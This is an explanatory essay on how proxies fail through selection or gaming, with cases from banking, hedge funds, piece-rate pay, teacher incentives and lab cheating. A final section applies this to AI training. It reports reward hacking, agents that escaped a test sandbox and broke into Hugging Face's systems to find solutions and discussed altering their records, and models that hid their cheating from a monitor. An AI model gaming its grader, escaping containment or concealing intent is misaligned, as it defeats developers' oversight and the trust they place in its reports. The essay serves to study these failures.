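Without intrinsic motivation, copying pushes practices all the way towards 0°, and more competition speeds this up. Braganza added a moderate intrinsic motivation and ran the model for 10,000 steps. The average angle fell but stopped short of 0°, settling at a similar level however strong the competition was. Value was highest when competition was about 0.2, down from 0.6. Braganza changed both the motivation and the length of the run, so this shift can't be attributed to time alone.

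Braganza also let agents choose their practice angle as well as their effort. The average angle settled about twice as high, so practices served the target better.

A simplified version of the model shows where the factor of two comes from. Suppose each point of score and each unit of value is worth 1 to an agent, and talent is 10. The agent picks the effort that maximizes satisfaction, which is score plus value minus the burden of working.

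| Practice angle | Effort | Score | Value | Satisfaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 8.5 | 8.5 | 6.0 | 7.3 |
| 11.25° | 9.1 | 8.9 | 7.5 | 8.2 |
| 22.5° | 9.2 | 8.5 | 8.5 | 8.5 |
| 45° | 8.5 | 6.0 | 8.5 | 7.3 |

An agent at 0° needs the least effort per point, but finds the work less satisfying, so it works less and scores lower than an agent at 11.25°. Selection favours the highest score, so copying moves the population to 11.25°. An agent that can choose its angle picks 22.5°, where satisfaction is highest.

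The ratio does not depend on these numbers. If a point of score is worth s, a unit of value is worth g, talent is t and the target lies at angle γ, the best effort at practice angle θ is

effort = (t/2) × (s cos θ + g cos(γ − θ))

Satisfaction is greatest at the angle φ for which tan φ = g sin γ / (s + g cos γ). The score, effort × cos θ, is greatest at exactly half of φ. In the full model, the angle of greatest satisfaction is only approximately double the angle of greatest score, probably because feelings about the score are more complicated there.

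Choice also made the population settle almost at once. An agent can turn by up to 5° in a step, so it can go from 0° to 22.5° in five steps. Copying is slower because it happens only when a losing agent leaves, which takes about ten steps, and angles that nobody yet uses arise only through small errors. Braganza expects real professions, where people learn some practices and choose others, to fall between the two versions.

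Freedom to choose helps here only because the agents care about the target. Without this intrinsic motivation, they would choose 0° immediately. The limit on selection also holds only because all agents care equally and newcomers copy only practices, so selection cannot remove the caring. In the simplified version, an agent who valued each point of score at 2 and did not care about the target would work at 0°, score 10 and beat everyone in the table. If newcomers also copied winners' attitudes, the whole population could still move to 0°.

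### Competing for talented staff

Employers compete for talented agents, just as Braganza's agents compete for places. *Bonus Culture* (Bénabou and Tirole, 2016) finds that when work has several parts and employers can't tell in advance who is talented, competition among employers drives up performance pay. This shifts effort away from long-term investment, risk management and cooperation.

A small example shows why a bank might knowingly offer too high a bonus. Suppose a star brings in 2 accounts a day without an incentive and an ordinary salesperson brings in 1. Both also respond to a bonus as in Baker's model, where a rate of b adds a surplus of b − b². This surplus is largest at a rate of 0.5, which adds 0.25. Rival banks compete until they break even, so a star should earn the equivalent of 2.25 after allowing for effort, and an ordinary salesperson 1.25.

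But if a bank offers the stars' contract at a rate of 0.5, ordinary salespeople will apply for it too, since it would be worth 1.75 to them. The bank would lose money on every one it hired. It can deter them by cutting the salary and raising the bonus, because stars have higher scores and so gain more from a bonus. The rate has to reach about 0.87 before ordinary salespeople prefer their own contract. At that rate, stars pad 73% more than at 0.5, and the surplus from the bonus falls from 0.25 to 0.12. As long as stars are a minority, a bank that went back to 0.5 would either lose its stars or attract ordinary salespeople as well.

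An employer with no rivals makes the opposite mistake of setting weak incentives for less skilled staff, which lets it keep more of what skilled staff produce. Bénabou and Tirole find that as competition increases, this problem shrinks at first, but then incentives for skilled staff become excessive. Total welfare is therefore highest under moderate competition, and the loss under perfect competition can be larger than under a single employer.

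Braganza also found a peak at moderate competition, but because too much competition makes agents give up. In Bénabou and Tirole's model, too much competition instead makes the best-paid agents work too hard at the wrong things.

### Funds that hide rare losses

Investors put money into funds with good records and take it out of funds with bad ones, and managers' fees depend on those records. *The Hedge Fund Game* (Foster and Young, 2007) shows that hedge fund managers without any skill can profit from this for years. Hedge funds are lightly regulated and often don't tell investors how they make their returns.

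The manager in effect sells insurance against an unlikely event, such as a sharp fall in share prices before a certain date. In most years the event doesn't happen, and the premiums make the fund appear to have beaten the market. If the event does happen, the fund loses everything.

Foster and Young prove that an unskilled manager can multiply a fund's return by any factor x in a given year and survive with a probability of at least 1/x. To beat the market by 11% a year, for example, the manager has to accept about a 10% risk of collapse each year. The chance of surviving five years is then 0.9⁵, or 59%. Before fees, the surviving funds end up 69% ahead of the market, but the average across all such funds, including those that collapsed, equals the market return.

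Suppose 10 of 100 funds have skilled managers who beat the market by 11% every year, and the other 90 have imitators. After five years, about 53 imitators are still in business with records identical to those of the skilled managers. Skilled managers now run only 16% of the surviving funds, up from 10% at the start. Even after 20 years, they would run just under half.

Hedge funds typically charge 2% of the money they manage plus 20% of any excess return. With a gain of 11%, these fees come to about 4.4% of the fund each year (ignoring growth in the market), whether the gain came from skill or from selling insurance. According to the abstract of the published version, *Gaming performance fees by portfolio managers*, no pay scheme can separate skilled from unskilled managers using only their history of returns.

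An imitator may be a con artist, but Foster and Young point out that they may equally be a manager who has had a run of luck and sincerely believes they can outsmart the market. The first case is gaming, and the second is selection, because investors' money spreads a practice that nobody designed to deceive. The outcome for investors is essentially the same in both cases. Foster and Young cite research by Agarwal and Naik which found that the returns of many funds that invest in shares resemble those from selling such insurance, but this doesn't show how many managers knew what they were doing.

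### Wells Fargo

There is good evidence that staff at Wells Fargo's branches changed their conduct. Witnesses interviewed for the independent directors' investigation said that bankers held back accounts in December so that they would count towards the January sales campaign. Staff turnover can't easily explain this, or the dip in the share of funded accounts every January, because mostly the same people worked there in the months before and after.

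The bank's internal investigators defined "sales gaming" as manipulating or misrepresenting sales to earn pay or meet goals. They counted 63 cases in 2000 and projected 680 for 2004. Some of the increase may reflect better detection, since the bank set up a task force on the problem in 2002.

The bonuses were not very large. In early 2012, a banker who made about nine qualifying sales a day could earn an extra $250 a quarter, and one who made 13 could earn $800. Pressure from managers was the reason employees most often gave for breaking the rules, and many feared losing their jobs if they missed their goals. The threat of being selected out therefore encouraged gaming, as it does in Braganza's model, where agents work to stay above the survival threshold.

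Selection at Wells Fargo worked in several directions. The bank dismissed about 5,300 people for sales violations over five years, according to Fox Business' *Wells Claws Back $75 Million More From Ex-Executives*. The total includes more than 1,300 in 2014 and 960 in 2015, according to American Banker's *Six takeaways from Wells Fargo's report on its sales scandal*. Removing people who had been caught gaming should, on its own, have reduced the gap between accounts opened and accounts worth having.

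Promoting people for their sales and dismissing those who missed their goals probably increased it. Witnesses said that the bank regularly promoted people for their sales, and that inexperienced bankers who sold a lot often became inexperienced managers. They also said that the bank sometimes dismissed or transferred staff who missed their goals. Two witnesses recalled that, in about 2013 or 2014, the personnel department gave instructions not to dismiss people for missing goals.

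The investigation did not establish how many people lost their jobs or moved because they had missed their goals. Dismissals for violations account for little of the 30% or more who left each year, but total turnover is a poor substitute for the missing number because other banks also lost many people. In 2010, turnover among Wells Fargo's tellers was 33%, compared with 28% at other financial companies, and among its personal bankers it was 27%, compared with 23%. Even the extra four or five percentage points might reflect pay or working conditions. The published figures also don't show whether the people who left had sold more honestly than those who replaced them.

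Arizona shows how hard it is to separate the mechanisms. Pam Conboy took over the region in 2007 and moved it from last to first in the bank's sales rankings within two years. A manager who reported to Conboy complained that district managers were teaching branches to open several accounts for a customer on the same day, using "false customer needs". Senior executives held Conboy up as a model, sent other regional leaders to study these methods, and had Conboy travel to teach them. (Witnesses said that many regions did not adopt Arizona's practices.)

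Some of Arizona's rise was probably gaming, since another manager reported that staff felt "as though they are manipulating the sales system". Some staff may have copied what they took to be good salesmanship, which would be selection. New hires may also account for part of the rise. If Arizona's turnover was close to the 30% a year that the whole network had later, up to half of its staff could have changed in those two years.

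### Are selection and gaming one phenomenon?

John and colleagues argue that cases like these all share one core mechanism, whether the pressure on the proxy comes from incentives, selection or something else.

The two formulas for the branch support them up to a point. In both, value changes according to how readily each trait or activity can change, multiplied by its effect on score and its effect on value. For selection, how readily a trait can change means its variance between people, while for gaming it means how little effort each action takes. But the two hypothetical branches show that these quantities can be very different in the same workplace, so knowing that a proxy is under pressure isn't enough to predict whether value will rise or fall.

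In one of the 20 commentaries published with the paper, Bartlett objected to equating the deliberate selection of actions with the unintentional selection of traits. John and colleagues replied that they meant only a "functional equivalence", which explains why proxies fail in both settings. This is more modest than claiming a single mechanism, and easier to defend. But functionally equivalent processes can still produce different results. Braganza, one of the paper's four authors, had already found that copying and choice give different practice angles with the same metric and the same motivation.

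Another commentator, Pernu, went further and proposed describing every case in the language of control systems, without mentioning goals or agents. John and colleagues answered that a control system's target state is a goal under another name. Dropping motives would also hide something important to someone managing a metric, because in Braganza's model caring about the target stops practices from drifting all the way to 0°.

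John and colleagues changed their account most in response to Kapeller and colleagues, who pointed out that proxies can also fail for reasons unrelated to optimisation. John and colleagues now distinguish "open" failure, in which the proxy was poor to begin with, from "closed" failure, in which optimising the proxy makes it worse. They warn that the two can call for opposite responses, because relying more on the proxy may help in an open failure but tends to make a closed one worse.

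In the first example of a ten-person branch, the initial average gap of 7 was an open failure, and only its later growth to 21 was a closed failure. That growth was the same size whether it came from selection or gaming.

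## Testing which mechanism is at work

A fall in the correlation between score and value doesn't show the manager which mechanism widened the gap in that branch. The correlation fell in both histories, and selection and gaming can lower it by the same amount. In the earlier model of value plus luck, keeping only the top 10% of staff lowered it from 0.71 to 0.38. It also falls to 0.38 if everyone stays and each person starts to pad their count by an amount unrelated to their value, with a standard deviation of about 2.2. A steady correlation doesn't rule out gaming either, since the correlation doesn't change when everyone pads equally.

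### Six signs and how they mislead

Other signs show more about who changed and when, but each can be misleading. The cases in the table come from an experiment with Rwandan teachers and related work discussed in *Recruitment, effort, and retention effects of performance contracts for civil servants* (Leaver, Ozier and colleagues, 2021), and from studies reviewed in *People, Practices, and Productivity* (Hoffman and Stanton, 2025).

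| Sign | What it suggests | A case in which it misleads |
|---|---|---|
| Speed relative to turnover | A rise too fast for turnover to explain suggests gaming, and a slow rise suggests selection | Performance pay seemed to affect Rwandan teachers' effort more in the second year than in the first |
| Bunching just above a threshold | Gaming, because people are steering their scores | Retail teams bunched at a sales goal where their pay did not jump |
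| Change on announcement | Gaming, because the firm has not yet hired or dismissed anyone | Low-performing teachers in Washington, DC, chose to quit |
| Reversal when the firm drops the metric | Gaming, because people can abandon a trick at once but the staff remain | A call centre cut its commissions, and its best sellers left |
| Dependence on knowing the rule | Gaming, because selection works on people who have never heard of the rule | Advertising performance pay in Rwanda changed who took the jobs |
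| Persistence in those who stay | Gaming, if the gap grows among people who were there throughout | Call-centre staff let more goods come back after their pay terms got worse, apparently in protest |

The speed of a change is most useful for telling selection from gaming when the change is fast. At a turnover of 30% a year, about 2.5% of the staff leave each month, so a count that doubles in a month can't be due to new hires. A slow rise could come from either mechanism, because people may take a year to learn what raises their score.

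Bunching shows that people are watching the number, as the software salespeople in Larkin's study were when they timed their deals, but it does not show that the sales are false. Kuhn and Yu, whose work Hoffman and Stanton describe, studied small retail teams whose commission rate rose slightly at the goal. A team that cared only about money should have kept selling, since each sale beyond the goal paid more. Many stopped near the goal anyway, which suggests that reaching it was a reward in itself.

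A reversal can mislead in both directions. The call centre cut commissions in one of its six divisions by enough to lower average pay there by about 7%. The most productive sellers became much more likely to leave, while the others sold about as much as before. A manager who saw only the division's revenue might have concluded that the same sellers were making less effort. Gaming can also continue after the scheme that encouraged it ends. In one of the laboratory experiments described below, people who had first competed for a prize later lied more under ordinary piece rates than people who had not competed.

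An announcement alone can change a firm's workforce before the firm acts on anyone's score. Leaver and colleagues cite research by Dee and Wyckoff, who found that weak teachers were more likely to leave voluntarily under Washington's system of linking pay to evaluations.

### Following the same workers at Safelite

Records of individuals give a more direct test. Safelite, an American company that replaces car windscreens, moved its installers from hourly wages to piece rates in 1994 and 1995. Lazear (1996), in *Performance Pay and Productivity*, analysed monthly records of 3,707 installers over 19 months. The new plan paid them about $20 for each piece of glass fitted and guaranteed about $11 an hour to anyone who would otherwise have earned less. The company phased the plan in, so most installers worked under both systems.

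A hypothetical shop has two installers who each fit 2 windscreens a day on an hourly wage. When the shop switches to piece rates, one speeds up to 2.4. The other leaves, and a replacement fits 3.6. The shop's average rises from 2 to 3, or 50%, but the installer who stayed improved by only 20%. If the replacement also works 20% faster than on an hourly wage, the change of staff raised the average by 25%, from 2 to 2.5, and effort raised it by a further 20%, from 2.5 to 3.

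Lazear made this comparison with a regression on the logarithm of daily output. When he adjusted only for month and year, log output was 0.36 higher under piece rates, an increase in output of about 43%. When he also gave each installer a separate baseline, so that people were compared only with themselves, the difference fell to 0.20, or about 22%.

Extra effort by the same people therefore accounts for about five-ninths of the logarithmic rise. The other four-ninths includes the change of staff, but it may also reflect the order in which the company introduced the plan, for example if faster installers switched first. Lazear's 2000 published version puts the total rise at 44%. Naked Capitalism's *Edward Lazear* (2021) attributes about half of that rise to effort and half to selection. Hoffman and Stanton call the rise "largely driven by sorting", which is hard to reconcile with the figures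 in the working paper.

The balance can also differ between two measures in the same company. Paid sick leave at Safelite fell by almost 60% under piece rates, but individual installers took about as much as before. Nearly all of the drop came from turnover, as installers who took a lot of sick leave left and installers who took little replaced them.

One weakness of Lazear's method is its assumption that new hires respond to piece rates as strongly as the people who worked under both systems. In an experiment that Hoffman and Stanton discuss, Brown and Andrabi asked teachers at a chain of private schools in Pakistan whether they would prefer a fixed raise or one based on performance, then assigned some schools to performance-based raises regardless of their answers. Under these raises, teachers who had wanted them improved their pupils' results by 0.09 standard deviations, while those who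 had wanted a fixed raise improved them by 0.01. If piece rates attract people who respond strongly to them, Lazear's method attributes some of their extra effort to the change in staff.

### Recruiting on one contract and paying on another

To separate a contract's effect on recruitment from its effect on effort, Leaver and colleagues randomly assigned 18 local labour markets for Rwandan primary teachers to different job advertisements in November 2015. In seven markets, the advertised contract offered a bonus of 100,000 Rwandan francs, about 15% of a year's salary, to the top fifth of teachers. In another seven, it offered every teacher 20,000 francs, the same amount on average. The other four markets had a mixture of the two. Half of the score for the large bonus came from pupils' test results, and the rest from the teacher's attendance, lesson planning and observed teaching.

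After the new teachers had started their jobs, the researchers randomly assigned each of the 164 schools to one of the two contracts, regardless of which one the teachers had applied for. An extra payment of 80,000 francs for staying the year ensured that no recruit lost money from the change, and nobody turned down the new contract.

Teachers who work for the large bonus but answered different advertisements face the same incentives, so an average difference between them shows the effect of recruitment. The effect of effort is the average difference between teachers who answered the same type of advertisement but work under different contracts. The table gives both effects on pupils' learning in standard deviations, with 95% confidence intervals.

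| Effect of performance pay | Year 1 | Year 2 | Both years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Through recruitment | −0.03 (−0.06 to 0.03) | 0.04 (−0.05 to 0.16) | 0.01 (−0.04 to 0.08) |
| Through effort | 0.06 (−0.03 to 0.15) | 0.16 (0.04 to 0.28) | 0.11 (0.02 to 0.21) |

In the second year the two effects add up to 0.20, and effort accounts for four-fifths of that. This share is uncertain because the interval for recruitment runs from a small loss to a gain as large as the estimated effect of effort. The recruitment estimate is based on only 18 labour markets, compared with 164 schools for the effort estimate.

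The advertisements did attract somewhat different people. The researchers gave new teachers 2,000 francs to divide between themselves and school supplies for pupils. Those who had applied for performance pay gave away a smaller share, by about 10 percentage points, but their pupils showed no sign of learning less. The contract also had no detectable effect on who stayed. About 80% of recruits remained into the second year under either contract.

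A manager can't assume that sorting accounts for the same share of an effect as it did in another workplace. A reform in Wisconsin let school districts pay teachers more flexibly, and Biasi estimated that about two-thirds of the relative gain in districts that did so came from better teachers moving there. Hoffman and Stanton suggest that sorting may have been weaker in Rwanda because the advertised contract did not vary within a district's labour market, so a teacher who wanted the other contract might have had to move or commute.

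### From a response to a failure

Both studies measure how people respond to incentives, but a response doesn't necessarily mean the proxy has failed. If value rises as much as the score, the scheme has worked, whether through more effort or better recruits.

At Safelite, value probably did rise. A badly fitted windscreen usually breaks soon afterwards, and the company knew who had fitted it. That installer then had to replace it in their own time and pay for the glass.

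In Rwanda it is harder to be sure, because the pupil tests used to measure success also counted towards the teachers' bonus. Leaver and colleagues tested randomly chosen pupils and added new ones in later rounds, so teachers gained little by coaching only the children who had taken the test before, but a teacher could still concentrate on the kinds of question in the test. The researchers also accept that teaching may have improved only while the observer was watching.

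To measure proxy failure, researchers would have to add a measure of value that doesn't affect anyone's pay, such as a later examination, and repeat each comparison using the gap between the metric and that measure as the outcome. Suppose a bonus leads the same salespeople to open five more accounts a month. If an audit finds that four of the five are profitable, the bonus has mostly produced real work, but if only one is, it has mostly inflated the count. Lazear's original comparison would give the same result in both cases.

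Side effects outside the score also matter. Brown and Andrabi checked for cheating and observed classrooms in Pakistan, and found more shouting and pressure on pupils under performance pay, mainly from teachers who had not wanted to be paid that way.

### Do dishonest people choose performance pay?

A bonus could also widen the gap by attracting people who were already willing to cheat. Researchers can test this in a laboratory by secretly comparing what people report with what they did.

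Faravelli, Friesen and Gangadharan (2014), in *Selection, Tournaments, and Dishonesty*, gave 119 people at an Australian university five minutes to solve number puzzles and then asked how many they had solved. Under a piece rate, participants earned $1 for each puzzle they reported solving. In a contest, they earned $2 per puzzle if they reported more than a randomly chosen rival, and nothing if they lost. Everyone tried both schemes and then chose one for a final round.

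Among people who had lied under both schemes, 40% chose the contest, compared with 24% of those who had never lied. After adjusting for sex, risk attitudes and other traits, the researchers found that earlier lying raised the chance of choosing the contest by 9 to 16 percentage points, depending on how they defined lying. When they treated some small overstatements as honest mistakes, the link held only for people who had lied under the piece rate, nearly all of whom had also lied in the contest. The contest also increased the share of participants who lied, from 45% under the piece rate to 63%.

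In *Don't hate the player, hate the game*, Dutcher, Glätzle-Rützler and Ryvkin (2016) report an experiment in which 196 students added up numbers. Contests led people to lie much more, but neither lying under a piece rate nor selfishness in dividing money with a stranger predicted who would choose a contest. Some able students apparently avoided the contest because they expected others to lie.

Dutcher and colleagues suggest that the Australian task may have provoked some of the lying, because half of the puzzles had no solution and participants may have felt entitled to compensate themselves. The results may also differ because the students in Dutcher and colleagues' study overstated their piece-rate totals by only 0.58 sums on average, compared with 3.29 puzzles in Australia. With so little lying, it would be hard to detect whether liars choose differently.

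Cheaters seem to seek out opportunities to cheat. In the first of three experiments in *Selection effects on dishonest behavior* (Houdek, Bahník and colleagues, 2021), people guessed whether a die would land on an odd or even number. In one version, they recorded each guess before the roll. In the other, they kept it in their heads and said afterwards whether they had been right. Honest guessers would average 5 correct guesses out of ten. People who chose the unrecorded version reported 7.3, compared with 6.1 among people randomly assigned to it. About half of this difference was already present in an earlier round, before anyone had a choice, and the rest appeared afterwards.

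In a later experiment, the researchers charged a fee to enter the unrecorded version. The fee deterred some people, but those who paid it cheated more. *Who Runs?* (2016) reports a similar pattern in a simulated election, where dishonest people were more likely to enter the race unless the entry stage was transparent to voters.

These experiments give stronger evidence that cheaters choose settings where they can cheat than that competitive pay attracts them. Many of the participants were also students playing for small sums. A bank's test must therefore keep the bonus from changing who applies. Otherwise, padding by new recruits could result from either the pay they work under or the kind of person it attracted.

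### A test for the bank

The manager of the ten-person branch can start by auditing a random sample of each person's accounts from both dates, including accounts opened by people who have since left. If the gap grew through hiring and dismissal, the three people who stayed will have the same average gap as before, about 11.7. If seven people changed their conduct, all ten will still work there, and their average gap will have risen from 7 to 21. The audit would not show whether the count caused either change.

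To find that out, the bank needs an experiment in many branches. Suppose it randomly divides 80 similar branches into four groups of 20 for a year. Two groups fill vacancies by lottery among qualified applicants, and two choose the applicants who opened the most accounts in the previous year. Within each pair, one group pays a bonus for opening accounts and the other pays a flat supplement worth the same on average. Turnover of 30% a year will create enough vacancies that nobody has to lose their job for the test.

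Two precautions keep the mechanisms apart:

- The bank promises all staff that their counts during the trial will not affect their jobs. Otherwise fear of dismissal could encourage gaming even where there is no bonus, as it did at Wells Fargo.
- Every vacancy carries the same advertisement, and recruits learn which kind of pay they will get only after they accept. As in Rwanda, a guarantee ensures that nobody earns less than they expected.

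For each salesperson, including those who join or leave during the year, auditors draw 30 accounts at random from before the trial and 30 from during it. They don't know which group a branch belongs to, and their findings don't affect anyone's pay. Six months after each account was opened, they check whether the customer asked for it, still uses it and brings in money. The gap is the share of accounts that fail multiplied by the person's monthly count.

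The last three columns of the table show hypothetical increases in the mean gap.

| Group | Vacancies go to | Bonus | Selection only | Gaming only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Lottery winners | No | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B | Lottery winners | Yes | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| C | Top scorers | No | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| D | Top scorers | Yes | 2 | 2 | 5 |

A larger increase in C than in A is evidence for selection, and a larger increase in B than in A is evidence for gaming. If top scorers also respond more strongly to the bonus, the increase in D will exceed the sum of the increases in B and C. If the change in a branch's mean gap has a standard deviation of 2 accounts, the difference between two groups has a standard error of about 0.6, so the bank would probably detect an effect of 2 accounts. The extra increase of 1 account in D has a standard error of about 0.9, so the bank could not be confident about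 it.

A wider gap in B shows that the bonus changed conduct, but the cause may be honest mistakes by hurried staff rather than gaming. To establish gaming, auditors should look for acts that make sense only as ways to raise the count, such as staff putting their own money into customers' accounts. The longer-serving staff in C have no bonus to earn, so if their gap grows too, they have probably copied the newcomers, which still counts as selection. If the count rises in B but the gap does not, the bonus has led staff to do more real work.

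The bank should also track customers who move between branches. In a New Jersey trial that Hoffman and Stanton describe, hospitals paid doctors bonuses for reducing the cost of treating patients. Alexander found that doctors sent healthier patients to the hospitals in the scheme but did not reduce the cost of treating similar patients. Salespeople at a bonus branch could likewise persuade good customers of another branch to open accounts at theirs instead, which would make the bonus look more effective than it was.

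## Checking scores used to train and rank AI models

The bank's auditors can look for gaming because they can assume that salespeople know what a count is, but nobody can safely assume that an AI model does. Scores still shape these models, because developers train them on one set and buyers use another to choose among the finished products.

### How training selects behaviour

A language model produces text with some randomness, so it can answer the same request in many ways. In reinforcement learning, the developer's software scores each attempt and adjusts the model to make attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely. The model is the agent, the developer is the evaluator, and the score, usually called the reward, is the proxy.

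Suppose a developer wants a model to repair faulty programs, and scores each attempt by whether the program passes automatic tests. In 99% of attempts the model looks for the fault, and 60% of these attempts repair the program and pass. In the other 1% it writes code that produces the expected answers without repairing anything, and 90% of these attempts pass. After each round, the developer trains the model to imitate the attempts that passed. The odds that the model takes this shortcut then grow by a factor of 0.9/0.6 = 1.5 per round.

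| Round | Attempts that are shortcuts | Attempts that pass | Programs actually repaired |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 60% | 59% |
| 10 | 37% | 71% | 38% |
| 20 | 97% | 89% | 2% |

The calculation doesn't require the model to know that tests exist, even though by round 20 it looks as if it has a plan to beat them. The arithmetic is the same as for the spread of pushy selling among the bank's recruits, with attempts in place of salespeople.

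The simulated laboratories had to wait for a random copying error, but most real training depends less on luck. It adjusts the model's internal numbers in whatever direction raises the expected score, so it can build up a shortcut in small steps.

### Does the model act on a picture of its grader?

Gaming also requires something inside the model that represents what the grader rewards, as distinct from what the developer wants, and that affects what the model does.

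A developer can check whether a model takes shortcuts out of habit or in response to its grader by changing only the grader's description. The developer could tell the model that automatic tests will judge its code, then repeat the tasks and say that an experienced programmer will read every line. A simple habit would continue in both cases, but a model that predicts what its grader will reward would probably take fewer shortcuts when told about the programmer. The model may have learned a separate habit for each familiar kind of grader, so the developer should also describe graders that did not appear in training. Habit is a poor explanation if the model adapts the first time it is given a strange scoring rule that conflicts with the user's request.

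Researchers could also collect answers that the grader overrates and check whether some signal inside the network tracks the grader's verdict or the answers' real quality. A signal that tracks the verdict would show that the network contains information about it. To show that this information affects the model's behaviour, researchers would have to alter the signal and see whether the behaviour changes.

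Many models also write out their reasoning before acting, and sometimes mention the grader. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing its models' hacking skills when agents escaped the test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. They searched those systems for the test's solutions and details of its scorer. They also wrongly expected the scorer to audit the records of their work, and openly discussed altering them. The scorer never carried out such an audit, so it could not have taught them to prepare for one. Their behavior therefore looks much more like gaming than habit, although earlier training with other graders may have taught them to expect an audit.

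A supporter of the selection reading can reply that reinforcement alone can produce ordinary shortcuts, and that a sentence a model writes about its grader may have no influence on what it does next. A supporter of the gaming reading can answer that current models follow long instructions, plan over many steps and adjust to rules they have just read, so it would be odd if they never took the score into account.

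The two readings, selection and deliberate gaming, are compatible. If attempts that begin by working out what the grader will check tend to score higher, training will make them more common, and selection will have produced a model that games the grader.

A model's written reasoning also becomes weaker evidence once it affects the score. *Fixed or just hidden?* (Hochberg, 2026) describes an experiment in which researchers penalised a reasoning model whenever a second model caught it cheating. After prolonged training, the model still cheated but no longer revealed its intent, so anyone who relied on its written reasoning could have concluded that the penalty had worked.

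If the model lost reward when it mentioned a shortcut and kept the reward when it stayed silent, training would favour silence just as it had favoured shortcuts, even if the model had never planned to hide anything. OpenAI gives this risk as its reason for not taking rewards away from attempts that its misalignment monitors flag. Hochberg argues more generally that penalising the misbehaviour a monitor detects can favour misbehaviour that it misses.

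### Picking an answer or changing the model

A developer can use a score without training the model on it. In best-of-n sampling, the model writes n answers and the software returns the highest-scoring one. The model stays the same, so this resembles promoting the top scorers once. Reinforcement learning is closer to copying winners over many rounds, because it changes the model that produces the answers.

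The difference matters most for rare tricks. If one answer in 10,000 contains a trick that wrongly earns a high score, only about 0.16% of batches of 16 answers will contain it. But if the trick turns up during reinforcement learning and its odds double every round, most answers will contain it after 14 rounds.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, compared the two methods at OpenAI. They scored answers with a reward model, a second network trained to predict which of two answers people prefer. Human judgements were too expensive to collect in the numbers they needed, so they used a large "gold" reward model in place of people. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they trained smaller reward models on most of those labels. They treated a smaller model's score as the proxy and the gold model's score as the target.

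They measured how far each method moved the answers away from the original model's. The distance, d, is the square root of the KL divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. For best-of-n,

KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

The gold score, R, followed a different formula for each method:

best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

Gao and colleagues estimated the constants α and β separately for the two methods. Roughly, α measures how much the gold score gains from optimisation, and β how quickly the gain wears off. With illustrative values of α = 1 and β = 0.25, best-of-n gives these results:

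| Answers to choose from, n | Distance, d | Gold score, R |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.18 | 0.83 |
| 100 | 1.90 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 3.16 | 0.66 |

The researchers settled on the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, then tested its predictions up to 60,000.

Reinforcement learning moved much further from the original model than best-of-n did, both to achieve the same improvement and before the gold score began to fall. Distance is therefore a poor way to compare how strongly the two methods optimize a proxy. When Gao and colleagues compared them at equal proxy scores, the methods looked more alike, although reinforcement learning started with a larger gap between proxy and gold scores and reached a higher peak gold score.

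Larger reward models, and those trained on more comparisons, remained more reliable under optimisation. A larger answering model started with a higher gold score and gained less from optimisation, but the gap between its proxy and gold scores was almost the same as for a smaller model.

Normally distributed noise can't explain why the gold score eventually fell, because it would only have made the score rise more slowly. Gao and colleagues mainly blame the extremal variant of Goodhart's law, in which optimisation pushes answers outside the range of the reward model's training data. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training data, a reward model may keep giving higher scores to longer answers past the point where length helps.

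They did not expect their results to cover models that deliberately manipulate a scorer, because the models of 2022 weren't capable of it. They warned that the formulas might fail once models were. After the July incident, relying on those formulas for current models would be unwise.

More recent theory shows that a small error in the reward can do serious harm. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) considers a reward that credits reaching the goal but also gives slight credit for a step towards it. Suppose solving a customer's problem is worth 100 points, but the model must then wait 999 steps for another chance. Gathering information about the customer is worth nothing in itself, but the scorer gives it 5 points a step. Solving problems earns only about 0.1 points a step on average, so the highest-scoring policy is to gather information forever without solving anything.

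### Scores that leave something out

A score can also measure everything it covers accurately and still do harm because of what it omits. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, model a designer who values several attributes but can include only some of them in the score. Their example is a system that recommends videos or articles. The designer values advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, and total value is the sum of the four. To represent the limits on users' attention and screen space, they cap the sum of the four attributes' squares at 100.

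Revenue is easy to measure and engagement quality is harder but possible to measure, so the designer scores the system on those two. Suppose the platform starts with high diversity and well-being, and no attribute can fall below zero.

| State | Revenue | Engagement | Diversity | Well-being | Score | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 3 | 3 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 18 |
| Highest value | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
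| Highest score | 7.1 | 7.1 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

Optimising a score that omits some of the attributes people value can raise total value at first but eventually lowers it. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if optimisation settles at a point that maximises the score, every omitted attribute reaches its minimum. For example, if the score counts revenue but not diversity, any remaining diversity uses attention that could raise revenue, so the system would give up that diversity for revenue. The proof does not depend on how the system reaches that point, so it covers both selection and gaming.

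An omitted attribute at its minimum isn't always a disaster, so Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also ask when the loss must become severe. They prove that optimising an incomplete score eventually pushes total value below any given level if an omitted attribute can fall far enough and a condition called compactness holds. Compactness roughly means that nobody can trade one attribute for another without limit and still keep total value above a given level.

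In *Against Proxy Optimization*, the philosopher Neth objects that this condition is both too weak and too strong. It's too weak because omitted attributes may not be able to fall very far. If the platform had started with revenue and engagement at 1 each and diversity and well-being at 4 each, its total value would have been only 10, and maximising the score would have raised it to 14.1. It's too strong because it excludes any case in which there is a limit to how bad things can get, though a score can do harm in such cases too.

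Neth proposes two replacements:

- Minimal Balance: every state with the highest possible value keeps some omitted attribute above its minimum. Maximising the score then can't give the best result, though it may still beat doing nothing.
- Actual Balance: some omitted attribute is above its minimum now, and any state in which it fell to its minimum would be worse than the present. Maximising the score then eventually makes things worse than leaving them alone.

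The platform in the table meets both conditions. The best state keeps diversity at 5, and a platform with no diversity could reach a total of at most 17.3, below the starting value of 18.

Neth also measures the damage in two ways. The ideal loss is the shortfall from the best possible state (20 − 14.1 = 5.9), and the actual loss is the drop from the starting point (18 − 14.1 = 3.9). If the effort of finding out and maximising the true value would itself reduce value by more than 5.9, the designer would do better to maximise the incomplete score, although leaving the platform alone would be better still.

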